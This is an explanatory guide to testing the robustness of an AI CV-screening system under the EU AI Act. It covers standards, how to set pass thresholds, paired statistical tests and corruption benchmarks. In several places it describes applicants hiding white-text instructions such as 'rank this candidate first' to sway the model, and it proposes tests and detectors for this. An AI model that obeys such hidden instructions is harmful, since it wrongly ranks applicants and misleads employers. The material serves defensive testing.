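*AI benchmarking* (2025), by the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, summarises a review of about 110 studies on the weaknesses of existing benchmarks. Many benchmarks fail to measure what they claim to, and some do not clearly define what they are measuring. Commercial motives can discourage self-criticism, and models may improve so fast that a test stops distinguishing between them. The researchers recommend clearly defined tasks and metrics, good documentation, and safeguards against gaming and contaminated data. If the supplier of the screening company's language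 model advertises a high score on a public benchmark, that score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model reads CVs.

The Joint Research Centre's other recent work on measurement concerns general-purpose models, which have their own chapter in the Act. The Joint Research Centre (2025) released six external studies on the compute, capabilities and risks of these models. The Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes work with the Commission's AI Office on how much risk testing is proportionate for the most advanced models. This work may improve evaluation methods generally, but it doesn't provide a test for hiring software.

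Two funding calls relate more closely to Article 15. Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* reproduces a 2024 Commission call, with a budget of €1.5 million, for a pilot facility to help national authorities check systems already on the market. Its planned results include a validated set of testing procedures. If the authorities adopt these procedures, providers will want to know what they contain, because an authority might use them to check a declared figure.

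The other call comes from EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, and offers up to €2.6 million of EU money for a project on measuring AI performance. EURAMET's *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes slow progress on technical testing standards to a lack of generally accepted metrics. It calls for methods to quantify the uncertainty of AI outputs and benchmark procedures based on standardised real-world data. The suggested fields include healthcare, infrastructure and industrial control, but not recruitment. A project that took the full three years allowed would finish in 2028 at the earliest, after Article 15 begins to apply to the screening system.

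## Deciding what the system must withstand and setting pass marks

The company measured its 85.0% recall on ordinary, readable applications. Before testing harder cases, it has to write down which changes the system must cope with and how much performance it may lose. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) calls such a statement a robustness claim. It identifies the model or system, the behaviour that must continue, the condition and an acceptance criterion. The claim must be specific enough for a test result to refute it, such as "On scans at 150 dots per inch, the system's recall falls by no more than 5 percentage points". "The system is robust to poor scans" is too vague to be refuted.

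The condition matters because passing one test is little evidence that a system will pass another. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what" and compares two neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers attacked the first, which detects kidney cancer, with six adversarial methods. Other researchers trained the second, which detects tuberculosis, on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both groups reported the area under the ROC curve before and after the change in inputs, but the first measured robustness to attacks and the second measured robustness to new patients.

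The provider should also list what it has left out, and why. "Justified exclusions" are part of one of the 43 audit requirements that Owotogbe and colleagues drew from 74 publications and put to 128 practitioners. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but the survey measured opinion, and nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit. In an example from *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), the developer of a track detector may argue that adversarial attacks are irrelevant to its use, provided that a team with expertise in safety, AI and the domain approves the argument. The screening company would struggle to argue this, because applicants control the files and gain from a better score.

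### The DIN SPEC 92001-2 process

DIN SPEC 92001-2 organises this work as risk management. It has separate chapters for adversarial and corruption robustness, and the table of contents from DIN (2020) shows the same five steps in each. For the screening system, they might look like this:

1. **Scope, context and criteria.** The company includes the PDF converter as well as the language model, and chooses recall as the main criterion.
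2. **Threat model analysis.** For attacks, the company sets out what an attacker can know and do: an applicant can edit a CV but can't see the model or the score. Corruption has no attacker, so here the company lists sources of trouble, such as phone photographs of paper CVs.
3. **Likelihood and impact analysis.** Poor scans are probably common, and each one may cost a suitable applicant an interview. Hidden text may be rarer, but it can put an unsuitable person on the shortlist in someone else's place.
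4. **Robustness evaluation.** The company measures how the system performs under each condition.
5. **Mitigations, or treatment of the risk.** The company might replace the converter or send unreadable files to a recruiter. It should then repeat the evaluation.

The specification contains 53 technical requirements in priority categories. DIN's *Robust AI* summarises several of its demands. Organisations must first develop general requirements for their own AI risks, and they must base risk reduction on the results of the robustness evaluation. They should carry out the steps in digital, simulated or physical environments, depending on where the AI will run. The screening company would have good reason to include physical tests, printing some CVs and scanning them on real office machines, because digital noise only imitates a bad scan.

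The specification also suggests dividing AI modules into risk categories. Part 1 of the series has two, which differ from the Act's. A module is high-risk if it has safety, security, privacy or ethical relevance, and low-risk otherwise. DIN's *Ensuring AI quality* gives automatic text classification as an example of a harmless, low-risk module. The screening system does classify text, but it also processes personal data and affects people's careers, so the company should treat it as high-risk. The English summary states that deviations from the requirements for high-risk modules are "either permitted or require appropriate justification". This is probably a mistranslation of "either not permitted", since the rules for low-risk modules are supposed to be less strict.

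A temporary consortium of about twenty organisations wrote Part 2 in 18 months. Stephan Hinze, managing director of neurocat, initiated it, and the members included Microsoft's German subsidiary, Bosch, Ernst & Young, TÜV Süd Auto Service, two Fraunhofer institutes and several universities. According to the OECD's catalogue entry *DIN SPEC 92001-2*, the authors named in the foreword developed and approved it. It is therefore respectable evidence of good practice, but weaker evidence of what specialists generally accept than a standard that has gone through national committees.

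Its age is a bigger problem for the screening company. The edition dates from December 2020, about two years before ChatGPT, and DIN still lists it as current. The table of contents has no heading on language models. The specification also describes adversarial robustness in terms of mathematically optimised disturbances, such as tiny pixel changes calculated by an algorithm. That description doesn't cover an applicant who types "rank this candidate first" in white letters. The five steps still work for a language model, but the company needs a newer source for its list of attacks. DIN (2024) has since published DIN/TS 92004, on identifying and analysing AI risks over the life cycle, which may help with the second and third steps.

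### Domain of use in the ISO/IEC 24029-3 draft

ISO/IEC (2025) is the December 2025 draft of Part 3 of the robustness series, on statistical methods. *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026), from the Greek standards body ELOT, lists 2 February to 27 March 2026 as the draft's dates, so the final text may differ. The draft is more specific than the German document about the order of work.

At inception, the first stage of the life cycle, the provider must specify and document the robustness objectives and their metrics. The provider starts with the domain of use, the range of inputs the system is meant to process. The draft suggests describing a domain through bounded attributes, which can be numbers, categories or text. For the screening system, the domain might be English-language applications for office jobs, in PDF or Word format, one to six pages long, with scans of at least 100 dots per inch.

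The provider derives the perturbations from the domain. It should describe their type, variability and intensity, and justify the selection. The draft recommends working top-down at this stage, for instance by splitting "scanned CV" into resolution, tilt and stains. Later, the provider can also work bottom-up, starting with unpredicted failures in field data.

The provider must then set thresholds and justify them in the documentation. If it can't do so at inception, it must do so during design and development, taking account of a baseline measurement. A new risk discovered during development needs its own threshold and justification. In every case, the provider must set the threshold before the assessment. Article 9 of the AI Act similarly requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. A company that decides a loss of 8 points is acceptable after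 learning that its system loses 7 has not tested the system, because it already knew the result would pass.

The draft distinguishes in-domain robustness, which concerns unusual conditions within the intended domain, from out-of-domain robustness, which concerns inputs from outside it. Its main example is a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise, a cheap microphone and technical terms borrowed from English are all in-domain conditions. Austrian German is outside the domain because its words and pronunciation differ. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers lets users learn how it handles Austrian German, but doesn't mean that its designers intended it for that use.

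Familiar kinds of input can also count as out-of-domain if their proportions change. The draft gives the example of a recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used on a group that is 80% male. The screening system has the same weakness because its recall was lower for applicants aged 50 or over, who made up a fifth of the suitable applicants in the test. If they made up three fifths at some employer, overall recall would be 0.6 × 75.0 + 0.4 × 87.5 = 80.0%, which is 5 points lower than in the test, even with no damaged files.

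Article 9 limits what a provider can gain by drawing the domain so narrowly that every difficult input falls outside it, because the provider must also consider risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Bad scans are an example, since employers will receive them whatever the instructions say.

The provider may also need to specify what the system should do when it meets a perturbation. The draft uses four properties that also appear in Part 2, the standard on formal proof:

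- **Stability** means that the output stays the same. A few typing errors shouldn't turn "suitable" into "unsuitable".
- **Sensitivity** concerns how far the output or the model's confidence moves. The company might allow an applicant's score to change by up to 3 points out of 100.
- **Relevance** concerns which parts of the input influenced the output, and whether a person finds this acceptable. A score that depended on the font would fail.
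- **Reachability** concerns whether an AI agent, acting repeatedly in its environment, can end up in a particular set of states. It would matter if the screening system also sent rejections and closed vacancies by itself.

Stability and sensitivity suit the screening system best. Relevance depends on people judging one input at a time, and according to the draft, generalising from their judgements amplifies their bias. Reachability is hard to assess by sampling, which can miss the few sequences of actions that lead to a bad state.

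### Ways to justify a threshold

Neither document gives a number. The ISO/IEC draft instructs the provider to base the threshold on the task, domain, use case, existing knowledge and good practice, which is sensible but leaves the decision open. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. Tamponi and colleagues propose standards for individual domains, supported by a shared and regularly updated collection of tests and thresholds. Nobody has built such a collection for recruitment, so the screening company has to justify its own threshold, and it has four main places to start.

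Article 9 requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets this as acceptable relative to the intended use. Suppose a vacancy attracts 10,000 applicants, 500 of them suitable, and one application in ten is a poor scan. About 50 suitable people will then have poorly scanned applications. If recall on those applications falls from the normal 85% to 80%, the system misses an average of 10 of these people instead of 7.5, so two or three more lose their chance at this vacancy.

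This is the most direct link to the law, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider it the only option for an entirely new procedure. But the calculation gives the size of the harm without showing that it is acceptable, and the company that decides what is acceptable profits from a lenient answer. The average also hides who is harmed. If poor scans come mainly from people who have no computer at home, the same people will lose out for one vacancy after another. A European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, should eventually give the analysis more structure, but Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026.

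**Human performance.** Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, derived requirements from experiments in which about 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in altered images. They used eight alterations, including frost, blur and changes in brightness, and measured the visible change on a scale from 0 to 1. For frost, they estimated that changes up to 0.84 didn't affect human performance, so a test should cover that range and allow no loss in the model's accuracy.

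The screening company could do something similar by giving recruiters worse and worse scans until their judgements start to change. The principle also suits hidden text well. A recruiter can't see white letters on a white page, so those letters shouldn't affect the score.

It is hard to decide which humans to compare the system with and how far it should exceed them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the standard should be the average person or the best one. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes average human performance as a promising basis for safety targets, but the targets it cites for self-driving cars range from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer. A human baseline is therefore not enough on its own to set a pass mark. In the screening example, recruiters also supplied the correct answers,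 so the company would need different recruiters for the comparison. A popular product also repeats the same mistake at every employer that uses it, whereas one recruiter's mistakes affect only one employer.

**The system being replaced.** If an employer previously used a keyword filter, the company can run both systems on the same damaged files. This comparison takes little work and is easy to explain, but its relevance depends on the new system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of skin cancer software, which should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-up but may need less accuracy if it only supplements a visit to a general practitioner.

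The main objection to using the old system as the standard is that it may have been bad. A filter that rejects every CV with an unusual layout is easy to outperform, and the Act's benchmark for providers is the state of the art. Even a good old system may be too low a standard if people could challenge its decisions more easily than the new system's.

**Published state of the art.** *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns requirements of the Act into automated checks, combines a published floor with the provider's own baseline:

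threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated loss)

The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The formula was designed for pass rates in attack tests, but the arithmetic also works for recall. With a baseline recall of 85% and a tolerated loss of 5 points, the threshold is 80%. If comparable systems achieve 82% on poor scans, that floor becomes the threshold, and recall may fall by only 3 points.

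The provider records each input with its source, so an assessor can dispute the floor or the tolerated loss separately, which a bare "80%" would not allow. The inputs are the weak point. The paper suggests HELM, a general test suite for language models, as a possible source for the floor, but a general benchmark is weak evidence of how a system handles scanned CVs. The baseline is the provider's own claim, so a modest claim makes the test easier to pass. The tolerated loss still rests on expert judgement, as the paper acknowledges.

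The company should use more than one of these arguments, because their weaknesses differ. Suppose recruiters who had no part in the labelling lose 5 points of recall on the same poor scans, and the old keyword filter loses 12. A maximum loss of 5 points is then reasonable, because the system would do about as well as people and much better than the old filter, and the harm analysis shows how the loss would affect applicants. If recruiters lost only 1 point, the company would have trouble defending a 5-point limit.

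### When a backup can stand in for a robust model

The model itself doesn't have to handle every poor scan as long as the system as a whole does, because Article 15(4) allows technical redundancy, such as a backup, and organisational measures, such as passing a case to a person.

Redundancy helps only if the backup doesn't fail for the same reason as the original. Suppose two PDF converters each fail on 4% of files, and the system needs only one to succeed. Both fail on 0.16% of files if their failures are independent, but the figure could remain close to 4% if they rely on the same text recognition software. The company therefore has to test the two together on difficult files rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

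A fail-safe must leave the system in a safe state. A machine can often stop safely, but when a screening system stops, applications go unread, and if it marks every unreadable file "unsuitable", it harms the people it should protect. The safe fallback here is to send the file, unmarked, to a recruiter's queue.

Handover to a person is suitable when the system can recognise the problem, the person has time to act, and the person can do the task better. It wouldn't work for a car that must brake within half a second. When a provider relies on handover, the ISO/IEC draft allows the assessment to focus on whether the system correctly detects when it should pass control to an operator.

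Whether the system passes can depend on how many poor scans the trigger sends to recruiters. Suppose 400 suitable applicants send poor scans. The system flags 360 of these files, and recruiters correctly accept 306 of them. The system identifies only 24 of the other 40 applicants without a recruiter's help. Recall is then 330 out of 400, or 82.5%, which is 2.5 points below the baseline and within the limit. If the system flagged only 200 files and the success rates stayed the same, recruiters would find 170 suitable applicants and the system 120. Recall would be 72.5%, far below the required 80%.

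False alarms need a limit too. If one application in ten is a poor scan and the system wrongly flags 10% of the rest, a vacancy with 10,000 applicants produces 900 files that recruiters review unnecessarily. At three minutes each, they take 45 hours to read, and a tired recruiter may start clicking through them without reading properly. The company should test the recruiters as well as the trigger, with a realistic number of files and a realistic deadline.

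For hidden text, the company has to rely instead on paragraph 5, which includes measures to detect and respond to attacks. A detector that sends suspicious files to a recruiter can be such a measure. But applicants may change their methods to avoid it, so a good test result on known tricks doesn't stay valid as long as one on poor scans.

### A specification for the screening system

The table gives a short specification. All its figures are invented, and the company would have to justify each one from its own evidence. Losses are relative to the 85.0% recall on clean files.

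| Condition | Domain | Range to test | Threshold | Main justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor scans | In | 100 to 200 dots per inch, tilted by up to 5 degrees | Recall falls by at most 5 points | Recruiters lose about as much on the same scans |
| Typing errors | In | Errors in 1% to 3% of words | Recall falls by at most 1 point; at most 2% of marks change | Recruiters' judgements barely change |
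| Unusual layouts | In | Two columns, tables, text in side panels | Recall falls by at most 2 points | Layout is irrelevant to the office jobs covered, and better converters exist |
| New language | Out | Applications wholly or partly in French, German or Polish | System sends at least 98% to a recruiter, unmarked, and at most 1% of English ones | Provider claims no accuracy here, but applicants will send them |
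| Hidden text | In | White or tiny text containing instructions or keywords | At most 1% of attempts turn "unsuitable" into "suitable" | Recruiters can't see the text, so it should have no effect |

Hidden text counts as in-domain because the ISO/IEC draft treats adversarial robustness as in-domain. The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations, so the company should add a row for scanned CVs that have a two-column layout, which may be harder than either problem alone.

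A limit on lost recall doesn't control how many individual results change. Suppose a test includes 400 suitable applicants. On poor scans, the system misses 22 whom it found on clean copies, but finds 10 whom it missed on clean copies. Recall falls by only 12 out of 400, or 3.0 points, although 32 people get a different result. This is why the row on typing errors has a second threshold.

The specification must also define how to treat uncertainty. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 points. The system passes if only the measured loss must be below 5 points, but fails if the whole interval must be. The stricter rule is better for a high-risk system, but it requires a larger test set, so the company has to choose the rule before collecting the data.

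The limit should also apply to important subgroups. Losing 20 of 400 applicants lowers overall recall by exactly 5 points, but 12 of those 20 could be among the 80 applicants aged 50 or over. Recall for that group would then fall by 15 points, to 60%, while recall for younger applicants would fall by only 2.5 points.

The ISO/IEC draft requires providers to keep using the same thresholds when they check a system in operation, so a lenient threshold chosen to pass the first test would also weaken every later check.

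## Measuring robustness to corrupted data and changed conditions

The screening company's specification allows recall to fall by at most 5 points on poor scans. To check this, the company needs a method of measurement and a rule for passing. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods describes five groups of methods and gives a pass rule for three of them:

| Method | What the tester measures | Rule in the draft |
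|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference in a metric, such as recall, between normal and difficult conditions | Robust if the drop is below the threshold |
| Targeted test | Share of test cases in which the system responds wrongly to a specified change | Robust if the share is below the threshold |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Estimated probability that an input makes the system violate a required property | Robust if the probability is below a critical value |
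| Separability | Estimated size of the smallest change that would alter a decision | None; for comparing models only |
| Curvature | How complicated the geometry of the network's outputs is | None; for comparing models only |

BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026) is identical to this draft, although the British catalogue labels it "Current".

### Performance drop

In a performance-drop test, the company measures the same metric in the same way under normal and difficult conditions and subtracts one result from the other. In the draft's rule, the normal data is "in-domain" and the difficult data is "out-of-domain", but its examples include noise and lighting changes, which can easily occur within a domain. The company can therefore reasonably apply the rule to poor scans, even though its specification counts them as in-domain.

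The company prints the 400 suitable applications from its accuracy test, scans them on worn office machines and runs the system on the scans:

| | Found on the scan | Missed on the scan | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Found on the clean file | 304 | 36 | 340 |
| Missed on the clean file | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 312 | 88 | 400 |

Recall falls from 85.0% to 78.0%. This 7.0-point drop exceeds the 5-point threshold, so the system fails under the draft's rule, which compares only the measured drop with the threshold and does not account for sampling error.

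The company can estimate that error quite precisely, because each scan is a copy of a clean file. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, define the drop in such a paired test as the share of results that change from right to wrong minus the share that change from wrong to right. Here that is 36/400 − 8/400, or 7.0 points. With b losses, c gains and n pairs, an approximate 95% interval is:

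(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The interval runs from 3.8 to 10.2 points. If the company had scanned the applications of 400 other people and found the same two recall figures, the interval would have been wider, from 1.6 to 12.4 points, because differences between the two groups of applicants would have added uncertainty.

### What a careful assessor would add

The provider has to show that the system meets the limit, and most of the interval lies above it. An assessor should therefore reject any argument that the system could be within the limit because the interval includes drops below 5 points.

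Sampling error can also let a system pass when its true drop exceeds the limit. If the true drop were 6 points, a test of this size would still measure a drop below 5 about one time in four, and the system would pass under the draft's rule. The stricter rule, which requires the whole interval to lie below the limit, would prevent most such mistakes. With 400 applications and a similar number of changed results, a system would then pass only if its measured drop were about 1.7 points or less. For a system with a true drop of 3 points, narrowing the interval to 2 points either side would take about 1,050 suitable applications, and the system would still pass only about half the time.

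The 7-point drop is the net effect of 44 changed results, 8 of which were gains. These gains aren't necessarily improvements, since a scan that blurs a gap in someone's employment history may put them on the shortlist for no good reason. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models that process images and text, using 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy by turning wrong answers into right ones, but these changes were unstable, and the models' confidence became a less reliable guide to whether they were correct.

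Next, the assessor should ask for results by resolution. Suppose that 300 of the scans had at least 150 dots per inch, and that the system lost 12 of those applicants and gained 6, a drop of 2.0 points. On the other 100 scans, it lost 24 and gained 2, a drop of 22.0 points. The average drop of 7.0 points is far from the result for either group. It also depends on the share of low-resolution scans. If only 10% of the scans had been low-resolution, the average drop would have been about 4.0 points and the system would have passed. The draft requires testers to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold, and to justify how they divide it. The company should set both the divisions and the share of scans in each before the test.

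A limit on the drop alone favours systems that were poor to begin with, so there is good reason to set a minimum score as well. A competing system whose recall falls from 76% to 73% on poor scans passes because it drops only 3 points, even though it finds fewer suitable applicants on those scans than the system that failed.

After failing the test, the company might send all low-resolution files to a recruiter and test the system again. It should use new applications, because if developers have adjusted the system to 400 particular scans, it may do well only on those scans.

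### Targeted tests of a response

In a targeted test, the tester specifies how the system should respond to a particular change and counts how often it doesn't. The draft's main example is CheckList, a 2020 method by Ribeiro and colleagues for testing language software. The tester swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to a social media post, and checks that the output stays the same. The tester can also specify a direction in which the output shouldn't move much. If the tester adds a positive sentence to a review, for example, a sentiment classifier shouldn't rate the review as much less likely to be positive.

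These are metamorphic tests, which check how two outputs relate, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. The screening company can run them on thousands of applications that no recruiter has judged. It might add typing errors to 2% of the words in 2,000 applications and find that 30 marks change. The failure rate is 1.5%, below the 2% limit in the specification, so the system passes under the draft's rule. But the 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 2.1%, so the system would narrowly fail the stricter rule. A useful directional test would add a qualification that the vacancy asks for and check that the applicant's score doesn't fall.

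A system can pass a stability test while being wrong about everyone, because a program that rejects every applicant gives the same answer however the input changes. Stability tests also cover only the changes that someone thought of. They work best alongside a test of recall for conditions where the correct response is obvious.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

Some failures are too rare to show up in an ordinary test. Suppose the PDF converter occasionally drops a whole page, but the company runs 300 scans without a dropped page. If the failure rate were p, the chance of 300 scans without a failure would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. More generally, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

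A bound of 1% allows ten lost pages in a vacancy with 1,000 poor scans. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 scans without a failure. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The rule also gives a minimum size for some tests. The specification requires the system to send at least 98% of applications in other languages to a recruiter. The company needs about 150 such applications to support that figure with 95% confidence, even if the system sends all of them.

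The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. If the 300 scans are ten copies each of 30 CVs, and the converter's failures depend on the CV's layout, the company has effectively run 30 trials and the bound is about 10%.

Statistical reliability engineering offers a way to estimate much lower rates. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, measure robustness as the probability of failure:

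P(failure) = P(s(X) ≥ 0)

X is a random input drawn from an input model, which describes how often each kind of input occurs. The function s measures how close the system is to failing, and reaches zero when it fails. For a suitable applicant, s could be the cut-off minus the system's score for the scan.

If one input in a million causes a failure, plain random sampling needs about 100 million runs to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10%. Webb and colleagues instead adapt multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. For the screening system, it could work like this:

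1. Generate 1,000 random scans and calculate s for each.
2. Keep the tenth that come closest to failure, and set a level at the lowest s among them.
3. Copy these until there are 1,000 again. Change each copy slightly at random several times, rejecting any change that takes it back below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares of scans that passed each level.

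If six levels each let through a tenth, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With ten random changes per copy, this takes about 51,000 runs, although the estimate is rougher than one from 100 million runs. The method also produces examples of failures for developers to study. Webb and colleagues report that it matched formal verification on benchmark problems and worked on networks too large for formal verification.

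Under the draft's rule, the provider sets a critical probability of failure in advance and passes the system if the estimated probability is lower. The draft also cites a 2021 method by Tit, Furon and Rousset that uses the same comparison as a hypothesis test for a network's local robustness, meaning its robustness around a given input.

The main weakness is the input model. The company can write software that varies blur, tilt and stains, but the result then measures the probability of failure on scans made by that software, which may differ a good deal from a real office's scans. The algorithm also stops and reports zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, so a very rare failure may go undetected.

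The draft groups two measures of uncertainty together and treats low values of both as signs of robustness. Shannon entropy is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one answer. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Treating low values as signs of robustness is questionable because a model can be confident, consistent and wrong. Dropout also requires access to the inside of the network, which the screening company may not have if it rents its language model from a supplier.

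### Measures that only compare models

Separability methods estimate how large a change to an input must be before the decision changes. One approach uses the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. If an applicant scores 8 points above the cut-off and the score can move by at most 2 points per unit of noise, noise of less than 4 units can't change the result. For a large network, testers can usually only estimate the constant from samples, and an estimate that is too low makes the network look safer than it is. Webb and colleagues note that one earlier method often estimated the smallest harmful change to be larger than a harmful change already known.

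Curvature methods assume that a robust network's outputs have a simple geometrical shape. The tester measures how curved that shape is and takes lower curvature as a sign of greater robustness.

The draft recommends both groups for comparing models but advises against using either as an absolute assessment. The screening company could use them to choose between two networks for reading scans if it has access to the networks' internal workings. It couldn't use them to show that recall falls by less than 5 points, because neither measures recall.

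### Test data and combinations

The draft distinguishes three kinds of dataset for robustness tests:

- **Common datasets** are ordinary data that represent the domain. The tester applies the perturbations automatically, for instance with software that blurs clean CVs.
- **Instance-level contrastive data** are pairs that differ only in the condition under test, such as a CV and a scan of the same CV.
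- **Set-level contrastive data** are two separate datasets, one normal and one difficult, whose main difference must be the condition under test.

The company's test paired each of 400 applications with a printed and scanned copy. Separate sets of paper and digital applications are often easier to obtain, because an employer may already have both. But people who apply on paper may be older or want different jobs, so a difference in recall between the sets may have little to do with scanning. The draft requires the provider to document and justify its choice of data, including the tools it used to generate or alter the data.

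The draft requires providers to test each perturbation separately where possible and also to test "meaningful combinations" of perturbations, a term it doesn't define. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because 15 types of damage at five levels each produce 2,625 pairings of two different types. The company should select combinations that have a common cause. A phone photograph of a CV, for example, is often tilted, blurred and shadowed at once.

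Two kinds of damage together can reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tested GPT-5.1 on questions about images containing text, with two kinds of damage applied at a time. Its accuracy was 61.6% on clean images and 49.0% on images with both coarse pixels and artificial snow. This loss of 12.7 points was 1.9 times the sum of the losses from each alone. Some other pairs lowered accuracy by about the sum of their separate losses, or by less. This was a small pilot with one model and ten pairs, so the ratio won't carry over to CVs, but the result is a good reason not to estimate combined losses by addition.

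### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Most research on robustness to corrupted data follows the design of ImageNet-C, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its creators used software to corrupt the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 types of corruption from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five levels of severity.

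Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For model f and corruption c, with E for the error rate at severity s:

CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] / [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)]

Suppose a model's error rates under fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, while AlexNet's are 60%, 75%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The model's corruption error for fog is the sum of its rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, which is 250/400, or 62.5%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, expressed as a percentage.

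In the original tests, ResNet-50, a later network, had an mCE of 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged images. On clean images, its error rate was 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error rate first to measure only the extra errors that corruption causes. They found a negligible change in relative mCE between AlexNet and ResNet, so most of the improvement in mCE came from ResNet being a better classifier in general.

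An mCE is useful for ranking models but is a poor pass mark. A corruption error of 50% could mean that the model is wrong on 40% of images and AlexNet on 80%, or that the rates are 20% and 40%, which are very different risks to a user. The choice of AlexNet is also arbitrary, and Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do. Beating a network from 2012 is weak evidence of meeting the state of the art, which is the Act's standard. Finally, the average gives snow the same weight as JPEG compression, although snow would rarely affect a system that reads CVs. A provider should weight the conditions by how often they occur in use, or set a separate threshold for each.

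### Training on the test conditions

Scores on ImageNet-C have improved a great deal. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the vision model of that name scored 19.6, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor (lower is better). The test used a simple classifier trained on top of the unchanged model.

Part of this progress may come from models' familiarity with the test distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that web image collections, on which many current models train, already contain the kinds of blur, noise and compression used in ImageNet-C. It therefore introduced six highly artificial distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures. It tested 58 vision models on them, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the images. Accuracy was much lower on average than on ImageNet-C and varied more between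 models. Nineteen people took a similar test in a laboratory, and the best models matched or outperformed the best participants.

Training a system on the kinds of disturbance it will be tested on isn't in itself a fault under Article 15. If employers send bad scans, the screening company should train its system on bad scans. But if the company uses the same software to damage both its training data and its test data, the system may learn patterns specific to that software. The company then can't tell from the test how the system will handle a scanner that produces a different kind of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions and ask researchers who do so to declare it. They cite earlier work in which networks trained on one type of blur failed to handle others.

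The remedy is to keep whole types of damage out of training and use them only for testing. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) does this for speech recognition in Javanese and Sundanese, testing on eight held-out classes of background noise. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) adds two newer collections to ImageNet-C, one with 10 further corruptions and one with 12 that imitate three-dimensional effects, and reserves all of them for testing. The screening company could hold back two makes of scanner in the same way.

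### Synthetic damage and real damage

Good results on simulated scans may not carry over to real ones, as Bondarenko and Nikitin (2026) found in a competition they describe in *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both*. Their system answered numerical questions about PDF documents and had to identify the passage that supported each answer. It got both right for 85.3% of the validation tasks but 13.6% of the final test tasks, and came 149th out of 163 teams. The validation files were clean digital documents, while the test files were low-resolution scans with a watermark across each page. The team noticed this too late.

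Afterwards, they converted the validation documents into grey, watermarked images at 72 dots per inch, close to the resolution of the real scans. With a vision-language model reading the pages, the system answered 75.6% of questions correctly on these images and 82.5% on the clean originals. It had answered 17.6% correctly on the real test with the same model.

The estimated loss from a simulation alone would have been about 7 points. The comparison measures more than scan quality, because the real documents were also dirtier and longer, with about four times as many text blocks, and their identifying codes were harder to reconstruct. The screening company would still need to find such differences before release. The task was possible, since the winning team scored 85% on the same scans. Bondarenko and Nikitin recommend checking the physical properties of the input early, including resolution,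 watermarks and whether the file contains machine-readable text, and testing a simulation against real examples before trusting it.

Synthetic tests are useful for deciding where to spend money on physical tests. Wei and colleagues used software to corrupt images and ranked them by how much confidence 44 classifiers retained in the right answer. They compared this ranking with the classifiers' results on photographs of the same images shown on screens and in print. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images ranked riskiest accounted for 67% of failures on screens and 45% in print. Ranking the images by the classifiers' confidence on clean versions instead gave 58% and 36%.

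The screening company could learn more by printing and scanning the fifth of its CVs that look most vulnerable than by doing the same with a random fifth. It shouldn't use the failure rate in that group as an estimate for all applicants, because it chose the group for being likely to fail. It needs a separate random sample for that estimate.

### Averages and the worst condition

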